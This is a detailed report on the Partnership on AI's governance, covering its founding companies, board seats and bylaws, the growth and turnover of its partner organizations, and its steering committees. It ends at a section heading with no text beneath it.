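# The Partnership on AI's partner organizations, their representatives and their influence on its work

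## How the Partnership on AI was founded and is governed

The Partnership on AI (PAI), in full the Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society, is a nonprofit in San Francisco. It brings together technology companies, universities, civil-society groups and media organizations to study how AI affects society and to write guidance for the people who build and use it. By 2024 it had more than 120 partner organizations. A small paid staff under a chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, does the daily work, and a board of directors oversees the staff. Large technology companies founded PAI, provided its first funding and still have employees on its board. Their power to make decisions, and that of the other partners, depends first on a few formal rules.

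### From a company project to a board of twelve

Several large technology companies announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) describes a nonprofit that DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, had formed with Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft served as interim co-chairs. *Partnership on AI* (Conn, 2016) lists the other leaders as Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon, Greg Corrado of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook.

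In the founding press release, reproduced in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, the companies promised to contribute money and research resources, share leadership with academics and other outsiders, and give corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on the board. They also said the organization did not intend to lobby governments.

They kept the promise about the board four months later. Apple joined on 27 January 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*), and PAI named its first full board the same day. MacDailyNews reproduced the announcement in *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). Six members came from outside the founding companies: Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley; Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who was also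 president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU); Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation; Dario Amodei, a researcher at OpenAI; and Jason Furman, an economist at the Peterson Institute. The other six were Horvitz, Rossi, Herbrich, Corrado, LeCun and Apple's Tom Gruber, who worked on the voice assistant Siri. PAI first called this body the Board of Trustees, but within months it was using the name Board of Directors.

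PAI described the six outsiders as independent. That label needs some qualification for Amodei, because Ravipati noted in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* that OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, had Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among its supporters. Still, the arrival of the six was a real change. In its 2021 *Frequently Asked Questions*, PAI traces its existence as a multistakeholder organization to their arrival. Later in 2017, PAI hired Terah Lyons, a former White House adviser on technology policy, as its founding executive director.

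Sources differ on how many companies founded PAI, mostly because some count Google and DeepMind as one. The headline of Parloff (2016), *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, lists five companies, with DeepMind included in Google. PAI's 2021 answers list six, adding Apple but still counting "DeepMind and Google" as one. Counting each company separately gives seven: Amazon, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Apple is included because, although it arrived late, it joined "as a founding member", according to TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*. Google and DeepMind shared one board seat, so the seven founding companies had six directors.

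### What makes an organization a partner

According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, an organization can apply to become a partner at any time of year, and the board must approve its application. After joining, for-profit partners must make a yearly charitable contribution, which PAI does not require of nonprofit partners.

The role of partner overlaps with several others and is easily confused with them. The seven founding companies are among PAI's more than one hundred partners. A funder is anyone who gives PAI money. Every for-profit partner is a funder because it makes a yearly contribution, but a foundation does not become a partner by awarding PAI a grant. A director sits on PAI's board, and the director's employer may or may not be a partner. A framework supporter is an organization that has endorsed PAI's Synthetic Media Framework, its guidance on AI-generated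 images, audio and video. An organization can endorse the framework without joining PAI, or join without endorsing it.

The board controls who becomes a partner through the admission process. Once admitted, partners will, in PAI's words, "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". This rules out a veto for any single company but doesn't specify what collective contribution involves.

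### What the board decides and what it leaves to staff

*Transparency and Governance* reports that PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and from not-for-profit organizations. PAI has made this even split central to how it presents itself. In a statement as executive director, Lyons linked the organization's "emphasis on equity" to the split.

The directors' job is mainly fiduciary. They look after finances and legal duties, oversee management, and approve the overall research and strategic framework, but they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this limit is meant to stop directors from dictating research results or recommendations, including any that could hurt the founding companies' profits.

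Directors cannot change the findings of a report, but they can vote on the strategy that determines whether PAI takes up the subject at all. The board also has power over management because it approves the pay of the chief executive and the chief operating officer, according to Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the yearly filing that US charities make public. Directors can therefore influence PAI's agenda, though none of this shows that they have used these powers to steer projects.

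Close supervision by the directors looks unlikely, though. In the same filing, PAI reported that each director gave about one hour a week, compared with forty for full-time staff. It had 28 employees that year, including heads of AI safety, media integrity and inclusive research. An hour a week is enough to read a strategy paper and question a budget, but hardly enough to draft guidance, so the staff do the drafting.

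PAI also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which requires directors and others it covers to disclose a financial interest to the board or to the committee considering the matter. As PAI summarizes it, the policy concerns proposed transactions and arrangements, so it is better suited to a contract with a director's firm than to the more common situation in which a director's employer sells the products that PAI's guidance covers.

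### Company seats before and after the 2022 bylaws

For the first five years, the founding companies' board seats belonged to the companies rather than to the people who filled them. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, from 2018, describes each founder's director as holding a term-limited appointment on behalf of the institution. When Gruber and LeCun left that year, Jerremy Holland of Apple and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of Facebook replaced them as their companies' board representatives. Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members*, from early 2020, refers more directly to an "Amazon seat" and a "DeepMind seat".

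The seat that Google shared with DeepMind was supposed to rotate every year, but it changed hands less often. Corrado of Google held it in January 2017, followed by Suleyman of DeepMind and then, in 2020, by Thore Graepel, also of DeepMind. Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, from 2021, lists both Graepel and Corrado on the board, which would have given the companies an extra director. The overlap probably reflects a handover, since ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a database page built from PAI's tax filings, lists Graepel but not Corrado for 2020 and the reverse for 2021. Ben Coppin of DeepMind then held a seat from October 2022 until 2025.

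The Partnership on AI announced new bylaws on 18 July 2022. Its *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes three changes. The board planned to grow to 18 members over three years, with the option of growing further. The bylaws now guaranteed a "multistakeholder balance" between directors from for-profit entities and those from public-benefit entities, which include nonprofit, public and academic organizations. For-profit directors no longer had to come from the founding companies.

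"Balance" is a looser word than "equal", and PAI has not explained the difference. PAI still refers to equal numbers on its governance page, but it used the same wording on its old website, so the passage probably predates the new bylaws. The numbers were not equal while the board was filling up. When the directors in ProPublica's lists are sorted by employer, the 2022 filing shows five from companies and six from public-benefit organizations, with nobody from Amazon. The 2023 filing shows eight and seven. A difference of one is still close to balanced, but it suggests that PAI no longer kept the numbers strictly equal at all times, if it ever had.

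Six new directors started in October 2022. Partnership on AI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity* introduced three of them, from the BBC, the Brookings Institution and Meta. A Partnership on AI release a few weeks later introduced Coppin, William Covington of the University of Washington and the former diplomat Angela Kane. In October 2023, the Partnership on AI (2023) appointed the first company directors from outside the founding group, Lama Nachman of Intel and Brittany Smith of OpenAI, along with Martin Tisné of the AI Collaborative. Six more appointments in 2024 completed the planned expansion, according to the Partnership on AI. One of the six, Prem Natarajan, had previously held Amazon's seat on the board. He returned as an executive of the bank Capital One, by which time Rohit Prasad held Amazon's seat.

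### The board of 2024, director by director

PAI named 18 directors in its 2024 tax return. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists the same 18 people with their employers. The table groups them by type of employer and shows whether each employer is on the list of partners in Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. That list is a year newer than the tax return, so it's a good but imperfect guide to who was a partner in 2024.

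| Director | Employer | Type | Is the employer a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Coppin | DeepMind | Company | Yes, founder |
| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Company | Yes, founder |
| Jerremy Holland | Apple | Company | Yes, founder |
| Joelle Pineau | Meta | Company | Yes, founder |
| Rohit Prasad | Amazon | Company | Yes, founder |
| Francesca Rossi | IBM | Company | Yes, founder |
| Lama Nachman | Intel Labs | Company | Yes, as Intel |
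| Premkumar Natarajan | Capital One | Company | Yes |
| Brittany Smith | OpenAI | Company | Yes |
| Jatin Aythora | BBC Research & Development | Public benefit | Yes, as the BBC |
| Esha Bhandari | ACLU | Public benefit | Yes |
| Lori McGlinchey | Ford Foundation | Public benefit | Yes |
| Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Brown University | Public benefit | One research group only |
| William Covington | University of Washington School of Law | Public benefit | One university lab only |
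| Angela Kane | Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation | Public benefit | No |
| Vukosi Marivate | University of Pretoria | Public benefit | No |
| Martin Tisné | AI Collaborative | Public benefit | No |
| Nicol Turner Lee | Brookings Institution | Public benefit | No |

If OpenAI counts as a company, the 2024 board is evenly split, with nine members from companies and nine from the public-benefit side. In 2017, however, PAI placed OpenAI's Amodei among the independent members. If OpenAI were counted as a nonprofit again, the public-benefit side would have a majority of ten to eight.

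Every founding company still had a director, with DeepMind filling the seat it shares with Google. But the founders' share of the board had fallen from half in 2017 (six of twelve seats) to a third in 2024 (six of eighteen). They still accounted for six of the nine company directors.

In the right-hand column, all nine company directors worked for partners, but only three of the nine public-benefit directors clearly did. Two more came from universities where a single group is a partner (a robotics initiative at Brown and the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington), and the other four worked for organizations that are not on the partner list. PAI seems to have chosen many of its public-benefit directors for their knowledge and background rather than as delegates of the nonprofits that had joined. The even split therefore protects the public-benefit side of the board without giving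 nonprofit partners half the votes.

PAI reported 19 voting members on its tax return, 17 of them independent, but named only 18 directors. The nineteenth may be Finlay, who had a seat on the board in 2021 while she was acting executive director. PAI also reported 18 volunteers, the same as the number of named directors, although it listed $5,900 in compensation for one of those directors, Esha Bhandari.

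In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the Partnership on AI (PAI) counted all ten voting members of its board as independent, while employees of Microsoft, Apple, IBM and other founders were serving on it. Independence on this form depends on a director's pay from PAI and business dealings with it, so a director with ties to the technology industry can still count as independent.

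### Changes in 2025 and 2026

On 14 August 2025 the Partnership on AI announced three new directors: Christina Colclough, founder of The Why Not Lab and an advocate for workers' interests in technology; Helen King of Google DeepMind; and Roslyn Docktor of IBM. According to the release, the terms of Coppin, Covington and Rossi had ended. Google DeepMind and IBM each lost a director and gained one, and Colclough filled the public-benefit vacancy.

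PAI's annual report for the same year lists only two new directors, Colclough and King, and omits Docktor without explanation. It's more likely that Docktor left the board before the report came out, or never took up the seat, than that PAI didn't count directors who replaced a colleague. King had also replaced a colleague and was listed. PAI has not confirmed whether Docktor left or never joined, so it is uncertain whether IBM had a director at the end of 2025.

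On 25 March 2026 the Partnership on AI announced that Jatin Aythora of the BBC had become chair. Horvitz of Microsoft had led the board until October 2023 and Holland of Apple after him, so Aythora is the first chair from outside the founding companies. The new vice-chairs, Natarajan of Capital One and Turner Lee, do not work for founding companies either. Holland, whose term as a director had ended, became chair emeritus. The announcement does not mention a successor from Apple.

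### Reserved seats and partners' votes

It is unclear whether any founding company still has a right to a seat. In its 2022 announcement, PAI opened the for-profit seats to other companies but did not write that the founders had lost their places. Up to August 2025, seats were filled much as they had been under the old system, with representatives of IBM and DeepMind succeeded by others from the same company. Apple's departure without a named successor suggests that founders no longer have a right to a seat, though the vacancy may be temporary.

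The 2024 tax return offers better evidence, and it is also relevant to the other partners. Part VI of the form has three questions about outside control: whether the organization has members or stockholders (line 6), whether members, stockholders or any other persons can elect or appoint a director (line 7a), and whether any governance decision is reserved to them or needs their approval (line 7b). An organization that answers "yes" to any of these must explain the arrangement on an attachment called Schedule O.

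PAI used Schedule O to explain a "yes" on line 3, about an outside firm it had hired to oversee its financial and operational management, but explained nothing for lines 6, 7a or 7b. If PAI followed the form's instructions, it answered "no" to all three. Partners would then have no vote on who sits on the board and no right to approve its decisions, even though PAI calls their application a membership application. A "no" on line 7a would also mean that no founding company has the right to appoint a director by itself. The board could still keep a place for, say, Microsoft and choose the person to fill it.

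This is an inference from a missing explanation, and filers sometimes leave explanations out, but the rest of the record is consistent with it. The board approves new partners, its own nominations committee managed the expansion, and Finlay credited the board with updating the bylaws. PAI has not described a partner vote at any of these steps. The bylaws would settle both questions, and PAI makes its governing documents available to the public on reasonable request, according to the tax return.

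## Which organizations have been partners

In early 2017 PAI had ten partners: the seven founding companies, the ACLU, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and OpenAI. By June 2026 it had 142. At the end of 2025, its partner list still included all seven founders and most of the nonprofits and university groups that joined in 2017, but almost none of the other companies that joined that year.

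### The count from 2017 to 2026

The totals below come from PAI's announcements, reports and website, except the one for October 2018, which Sarah Dai reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

| Date | Partners | Known arrivals since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 32 | 22 in May |
| October 2017 | 53 | 21 in October |
| October 2018 | More than 70 | Baidu, among others |
| September 2019 | 100 | Groups of ten, nine and eleven |
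| End of 2024 | 128 | At least 16 in 2022 and 2023, then 17 in 2024 |
| October 2025 | More than 140 | Three in March, ten in October |
| June 2026 | 142 | Five in April |

The Partnership on AI (PAI) grew fastest at the start. Its membership almost doubled between October 2017 and September 2019, when it announced that it had reached 100 organizations in 12 countries. Over the next five years it had a net gain of only 28 partners, although 17 joined in 2024 alone, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report*. At least 16 others joined in 2022 and 2023, judging by PAI's announcements and the dated entries in Partnership on AI's *Organization*, the index of partners on its website. Since at least 33 partners joined in those five years, at least five left, and probably more.

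The fullest recent list is in the annual report for 2025, where the Partnership on AI thanks 141 organizations under a heading that covers both funders and partners. All of them appear to be partners, rather than funders that never joined, because the Partnership had 128 partners at the end of 2024 and added 13 in 2025, which makes 141.

PAI's 2025 list of partners is probably complete, or very close to it. In its report for 2024, PAI thanked 118 partners by name, ten fewer than it counted. All 118 are on the 2025 list, along with 12 of the 13 newcomers (the other, Mastercard, was already on the earlier list) and 11 more organizations. Eight of those 11 are philanthropies, such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, which PAI may have left off the earlier list because it thanked funders separately in that report.

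Five organizations joined in April 2026, which should have brought the total to 146, but PAI's *Our Partners* gave 142 in June. Four partners may have left, or PAI may count differently on its website, for instance by treating Google and its charitable arm, Google.org, as one partner. The website and the reports have disagreed before. In 2025 the website still listed The New York Times as an industry partner, but neither annual list includes it.

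The total has almost certainly risen since June. Partnership on AI announced six new partners on 10 September 2026 and eight on 8 October in its *Latest Posts*. If no partners have left since June, it now has 156.

### Companies are a minority of partners

PAI's website sorts partners into industry, academic and nonprofit organizations. Judging by the number of index pages, at ten entries a page, PAI had about 26 industry partners in early 2026, about as many academic partners in September 2025, and more than 70 nonprofit partners in 2025. These estimates are good enough to show that companies make up less than a fifth of the membership.

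In May 2017, 15 of the 32 partners were companies. Companies' share of the partners has since fallen by more than half, but they have continued to hold about half of the board seats. As a result, roughly one in three industry partners had an employee on the board in 2024, compared with at most one in twenty academic and nonprofit partners.

The nonprofit class is also less separate from industry than its name suggests. It includes Software.org, a foundation set up by the software industry's trade association BSA, and Impact AI, a French group with more than 100 member companies and organizations. The Partnership on AI also puts the BBC in this class. Most of the class, though, consists of organizations with no obvious commercial stake in AI:

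- Rights and advocacy groups include the ACLU, the free-expression group Article 19, the LGBTQ organization GLAAD and WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses.
- Among the media organizations are the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada and the Associated Press.
- Ford, MacArthur, Surdna and Skoll are among the grant-making foundations.
- Three United Nations bodies are partners: UNICEF, the UN Development Programme and the UN Population Fund.

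The 2025 list includes United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers, but no trade unions, even though the Partnership has a program on AI and labor.

An academic partner is usually a single laboratory or center, such as the MIT Media Lab, the Oxford Internet Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A university's name on the list therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the university as a whole takes part in PAI.

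Many industry partners use AI but don't develop the most advanced models. They include the banks Capital One and JPMorganChase, the payments company Mastercard, the law firm A&O Shearman, the advertising group Interpublic, and Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores.

By October 2025 the Partnership on AI had partners in 17 countries, only five more than in 2019. Most partners are still from the United States, Britain and Canada. India has the Centre for Internet & Society and Wadhwani AI, and Africa has Code for Africa and the Alliance for Africa's Intelligence. Data Privacy Brasil appears to be the only partner from Latin America.

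### AI developers that belong and those that do not

The 2025 list includes OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit that releases its models openly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most conspicuous absence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of PAI's first directors. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and all the large Chinese developers are also missing. None of these companies was among the five partners that joined in April 2026. At least one of the partners that joined in September came from industry, so the absences are certain only up to the spring of 2026.

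PAI can therefore bring most, but not all, of the leading American developers into a discussion as partners. A developer that isn't a partner can still send someone to a workshop, but it has no membership to lose if it ignores PAI's advice.

### The newcomers of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Partnership on AI admitted Mastercard, the research program Responsible AI UK and Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose, a group that advises companies on their social role. The ten organizations that joined in October were more varied, and several of them test AI systems. Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit, runs evaluations, and Resaro, which has headquarters in Singapore and Europe, sells testing tools. The Korea AI Safety Institute evaluates risks from AI models for South Korea, which makes it the clearest example of a government body among the partners.

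Two of the others, EqualAI and SeedAI, work on AI governance and policy in the United States. Mila is a large academic institute for deep learning in Montreal, and Concordia AI is an AI safety social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Impact AI joined from France. Invisible Technologies sells data and training services to model developers. It names two of PAI's founders, Microsoft and Amazon (through its cloud business), as customers, so it depends on them commercially.

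Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, was the last organization in the group. It had worked with PAI for at least a year before it became a partner. As a supporter of the Synthetic Media Framework, it had contributed a case study that PAI published in 2024.

The five new partners in April 2026 were DLA Piper, ELLIS Alicante, MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation and Windfall Trust. According to the Partnership on AI, they add expertise in law, research, technical standards, public infrastructure and economic foresight. DLA Piper is a global law firm, and ELLIS Alicante is a Spanish research foundation. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks, including one for AI risk called AILuminate. The Open Library Foundation supports open-source software for libraries, and Windfall Trust works on how to share the economic gains from advanced AI.

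The Partnership on AI says two of the six partners that joined in September are academic: the Multiracial Democracy Project and the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering.

The eight partners that PAI announced in October 2026 all work on mental health and well-being. On the same day, PAI announced a new program on AI and psychological well-being. PAI's *AI & Human Connection* describes an earlier workshop on AI and suicide prevention, held in March 2026, after which PAI planned guidance on how chatbots should respond to people in a mental health crisis. The first version is due in late 2026.

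PAI did something similar in 2018. It began to study synthetic media that year, and in November it admitted several media organizations, saying that AI-made news and images made their perspective important (Partnership on AI, 2018). In both cases PAI seems to have chosen a subject and then recruited partners who knew about it. The newcomers could still shape the details, and some of the eight may have attended the March workshop, but they joined an existing program rather than proposing one.

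### Baidu's membership, 2018 to 2020

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, became PAI's first Chinese member on 16 October 2018, as the Partnership on AI (2018) announced. It had left by mid-June 2020.

Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told *Wired* that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook for leaving and hoped to resume its membership in 2021. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) reproduces her remarks. Baidu said that it shared PAI's vision and was "in discussions about renewing our membership", according to IndiaAI, an Indian government website.

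*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that outside experts suspected rising tension between the United States and China had more to do with Baidu's decision to leave. It also cites *Wired*'s estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership, compared with Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002 percent of that revenue.

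Baidu could afford the fee, which makes the financial explanation seem weak, but companies do cut small outside commitments when business is poor, and the pandemic hurt many businesses in the first half of 2020. The experts inferred a political motive from the timing, which Baidu never confirmed. Baidu is on neither the 2024 nor the 2025 list, so the renewal it was discussing seems not to have happened. Concordia AI and the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy now give PAI some connection to China, but neither is a Chinese technology company.

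### Early partners missing from the list

Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) lists the members as of May 2017. Together with the October group, they total 53 organizations, 38 of which are on the 2025 list.

| When they joined | On the 2025 list | Missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Founding companies | All 7 | None |
| Other companies, May 2017 | 2 of 8: Intel, Sony | Cogitai, eBay, McKinsey, Salesforce, SAP, Zalando |
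| Other companies, October 2017 | 0 of 4 | Accenture, Affectiva, Element AI, NVIDIA |
| Nonprofits before May 2017 | All 3: AAAI, ACLU, OpenAI | None |
| Nonprofit and academic, May 2017 | 11 of 14: AI Forum of New Zealand, Allen Institute for AI, Center for Democracy and Technology, Centre for Internet & Society, Data & Society, Digital Asia Hub, Future of Privacy Forum, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, UNICEF, Upturn, XPRIZE | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Future of Humanity Institute, Human Rights Watch |
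| Nonprofit and academic, October 2017 | 15 of 17: AI Now Institute, Article 19, Association for Computing Machinery, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Center for Information Technology Policy, Fraunhofer IAO, Future of Life Institute, Hastings Center, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (now through a different unit), Markkula Center, Omidyar Network, Oxford Internet Institute, Tech Policy Lab, Tufts robotics lab, UCL Engineering | Amnesty International, Doteveryone |

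Ten of the twelve companies that joined in 2017 after the founders are missing from the partner list, compared with five of the 31 nonprofit and academic organizations that joined that year. Money probably explains part of the difference. A company has to decide each year whether membership is worth its contribution, while a nonprofit can stay for free, even if it does very little with PAI. A nonprofit's presence on the list is therefore weaker evidence of support than a company's.

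Some organizations are missing from the list because other companies bought them (Cogitai, Affectiva and Element AI) or because they closed (Doteveryone and the Future of Humanity Institute). Leaving the list doesn't always end an organization's relationship with PAI. Salesforce is missing, but in PAI's 2025 report its chief ethics officer, Paula Goldman, described the company's work on a PAI steering committee.

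Partners can also leave and rejoin with little notice. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, joined in October 2017. Omidyar Network's *Partnership on AI welcomes Demos, Ingka Group* (2024) lists it among the new partners again in September 2024, so its first membership had presumably lapsed.

The absence of three rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, is harder to explain. Amnesty probably left first. An undated list on the Partnership on AI's former website omits both Amnesty and Access Now, a digital-rights group that resigned publicly in 2020. PAI had more than 100 partners by then, so the list must date from after Access Now's departure. Human Rights Watch stayed at least until June 2020, if *The Batch* was right to name it as a member when Baidu left. Each of the three may have resigned over a disagreement, as Access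 Now did, or let its membership lapse.

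## Whom partners send and where they sit

PAI calls the people who take part on a partner organization's behalf representatives. It has used the term since at least May 2017, when 22 organizations joined at the same time. In the announcement, reproduced in eBay's *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*, PAI wrote that the new partners "and their named representatives" would work with the board to define a shared vision.

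### Representatives, directors and invited experts

PAI named representatives for only seven of the 22 organizations. Four worked for companies: Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories; Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce; Yinyin Liu of Intel; and Markus Noga of SAP. The other three were Chris Fabian of UNICEF's innovation office, Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

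PAI does not appear to have published a full list of its partners' representatives. Its partner page and annual reports name only the organizations, though it has occasionally given totals for representatives. In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons (2018) told a congressional subcommittee that more than 120 representatives from just over 50 partners were contributing to PAI's first working groups. That is an average of more than two per partner, so some partners must have sent several people.

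A representative does not have to be the partner's employee. Heer (2018) wrote *The Partnership on AI* as a representative of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, while working as a professor at the University of Washington.

Representatives speak for their partner organization, while directors owe their duties to PAI. Google DeepMind has people in both roles. Helen King joined PAI's board in 2025, and Joslyn Barnhart represents the company on the European Steering Committee. If the company's interests conflict with PAI's, King has to put PAI first, but Barnhart is free to argue for the company. One person can also do both jobs, as Francesca Rossi of IBM did. She sat on PAI's board for years and also joined its policy committee.

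PAI also invites some experts as individuals. They may work for a partner, but they don't speak for it, and they can keep their place when they change jobs. PAI rarely explains whether it invited a committee member as an individual or as a partner's representative, so this often becomes clear only when the member changes jobs.

### Meetings for all partners

Partnership on AI's *How We Work*, an undated page from when PAI had nearly 100 partners, describes quarterly partner-only meetings that kept partners up to date on PAI's programs and let them meet one another.

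By 2025 PAI held a quarterly video call, Community Connect. According to Partnership on AI's *Q2 2025*, the 7 May call was scheduled for 45 minutes and was open to all partners and some guests. PAI offered them a preview of its work and off-the-record comments from its leaders. It listed nothing for partners to decide, and 45 minutes would give more than a hundred organizations very little time to decide anything.

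The largest gathering is held annually and began as the All Partners Meeting in Berlin in October 2017. Representatives of more than 80 member organizations attended the second, in San Francisco on 14 November 2018, according to Partnership on AI's *Building a Community of Practice* (2018). They heard from directors, staff and outside experts, and the working groups met the next day. PAI held the 2019 meeting in London and moved the 2020 one online, with three days of "town halls", according to Partnership on AI's *All Partners Meeting 2020* (2020).

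PAI now calls its annual gathering the Partner Forum. Recent forums were in Seattle in 2024, San Francisco in October 2025 and Geneva in July 2026. According to PAI's *2025 PAI Partner Forum*, partners get a place automatically, while staff review applications from everyone else.

The Partnership on AI's agenda for Geneva had two panels, an interview and a keynote in two hours, followed by about an hour of conversation and drinks. It included no vote or business session. The Partnership invited partners to help shape a new yearly progress report and a new public registry of what organizations are doing about responsible AI.

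The Partnership on AI conceded in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) that AI governance gatherings, including its own, are often too expensive for civil-society groups and people from poorer countries to attend. Nonprofits pay nothing to be partners, but they may still struggle to afford travel to a gathering in Geneva.

### Workshops and pilots

Workshops are smaller and have no fixed timetable. PAI calls one when it needs advice on a particular question for a program, and it invites outsiders as well as partners. In 2024, PAI and the software platform GitHub brought together more than 50 experts to discuss safeguards for open foundation models, which are large AI models that others can download and adapt. PAI has also held partner-only roundtables on marketing, psychology and the use of demographic data. Participants can influence the resulting guidance, but PAI's staff usually write it.

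In a pilot, a partner or another organization tries out PAI's recommendations on its own systems. It assesses its current practices, chooses which systems to improve, and reports on how the work went. PAI uses the findings to improve its templates and tools. In 2024, it published three pilot reports from ABOUT ML, its project on documenting machine-learning systems. A pilot gives an organization more control than a workshop does, but only over its own systems.

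### From open working groups to invited committees

PAI originally planned a powerful committee that could commission work as well as give advice. Its January 2017 statement, reproduced by MacDailyNews (2017), announced an Executive Steering Committee alongside the board. The Sociable's *Partnership on AI holds 1st board meeting, research activities to be announced* (2017) says the committee was to "guide, commission, and evaluate activities" within limits set by the board.

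That October, the Partnership on AI said that under Lyons it would create "a diverse steering committee of cross-sector advisors." This may have been the same idea, described more softly. PAI does not seem to have announced members for either committee, so it's doubtful that either one ever met.

Working groups did meet. Lyons told Congress that partners could opt into them and that each had two co-chairs, one from a for-profit partner and one from a nonprofit. Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters* names the first six, in August 2018:

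- **AI, Labor, and the Economy:** Elonnai Hickok of the Centre for Internet & Society and Michael Chui of McKinsey.
- **Safety-Critical AI:** Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft.
- **Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI:** Edward Felten of Princeton and Verity Harding of DeepMind.

By then more than 150 people were taking part. The members and co-chairs wrote their own charters and had some freedom to choose projects. Heer, who belonged to the fairness group, reported that it met in London in May 2018 and at Princeton in August. The London meeting produced four projects, including a set of introductory papers and an effort to find out how underrepresented communities could be heard in technology policy. PAI launched two more groups that November.

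The groups were open to any partner, but not every partner had the time to take part. Lyons acknowledged that the work was often voluntary and that this was particularly hard for civil-society organizations. PAI was planning a program to support them.

A partner could join a working group by volunteering, but it needs an invitation to join a steering committee. The Partnership on AI (PAI) describes steering committees as small groups of "invited Partners and other experts" that meet regularly to advise its programs. PAI has not explained when or why it came to rely on these committees, and it still mentioned working groups in a job advertisement in 2026.

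PAI invited the members of one early committee itself, in 2020, which let it bring in organized labor even without a union among its partners. Partnership on AI's *Welcoming The AI Shared Prosperity Initiative Steering Committee* names 23 experts who would guide a research agenda on AI and the economy. They included staff from Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI, IBM and Intel, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu and Damon Silvers, policy director of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions.

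### The policy, philanthropy and enterprise committees

PAI has since set up four more committees. The table compares their latest published membership with PAI's 2025 list of partners.

| Committee | Launched | Members | Members from partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | October 2023 | 19 | 10 |
| Philanthropy | March 2024 | 18 | 14 |
| Enterprise AI | 2025 | 15 | 11 |
| European | December 2025 | 18 | 16 |

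The policy committee draws most heavily on outsiders. PAI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* calls it an advisory body and lists members from the Gates Foundation, the OECD and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. PAI wrote that it had chosen people who would disagree constructively. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* gives the committee 14 members, so it has probably grown.

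The Partnership on AI (2024) named 17 people to its philanthropy committee, mostly from foundations and nonprofits, to "define and guide" philanthropic projects that use AI for social benefit. One member came from Cohere, which was not a partner. By the end of the year, two members had left and three had joined, including Sandra Topic of Amazon Web Services.

The enterprise committee deals with companies that use AI in their own operations. It grew out of two workshops that PAI held with Salesforce's support and that more than 20 organizations attended, according to Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI Steering Committee*. When PAI launched the committee, Finlay called its 11 members "a new group of Partners", but one of them was Paula Goldman of Salesforce, which was not on that year's partner list.

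Partnership on AI's *Enterprise AI* now lists 15 members, with Kathy Baxter of Salesforce in place of Goldman. Salesforce appears to have passed its seat from one employee to another. By contrast, PAI apparently wanted Trooper Sanders regardless of employer. Sanders joined the philanthropy committee from the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust and later appeared on the enterprise committee from Predawn.ai.

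Together, the four committees have members from 40 partners, so about 100 partners have nobody on any of them. The law firm A&O Shearman has someone on three. Of the seven founding companies, only Meta has no members on them. PAI may have other committees whose members it hasn't published, but it seems to know that many partners are left out. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Head of Partnerships*, includes the task of connecting every partner to PAI's work, even those without a place on a working group or committee.

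None of the four launch announcements gives a committee the power to approve a publication, spend money or overrule staff, and none sets a number of meetings.

### The European committee, member by member

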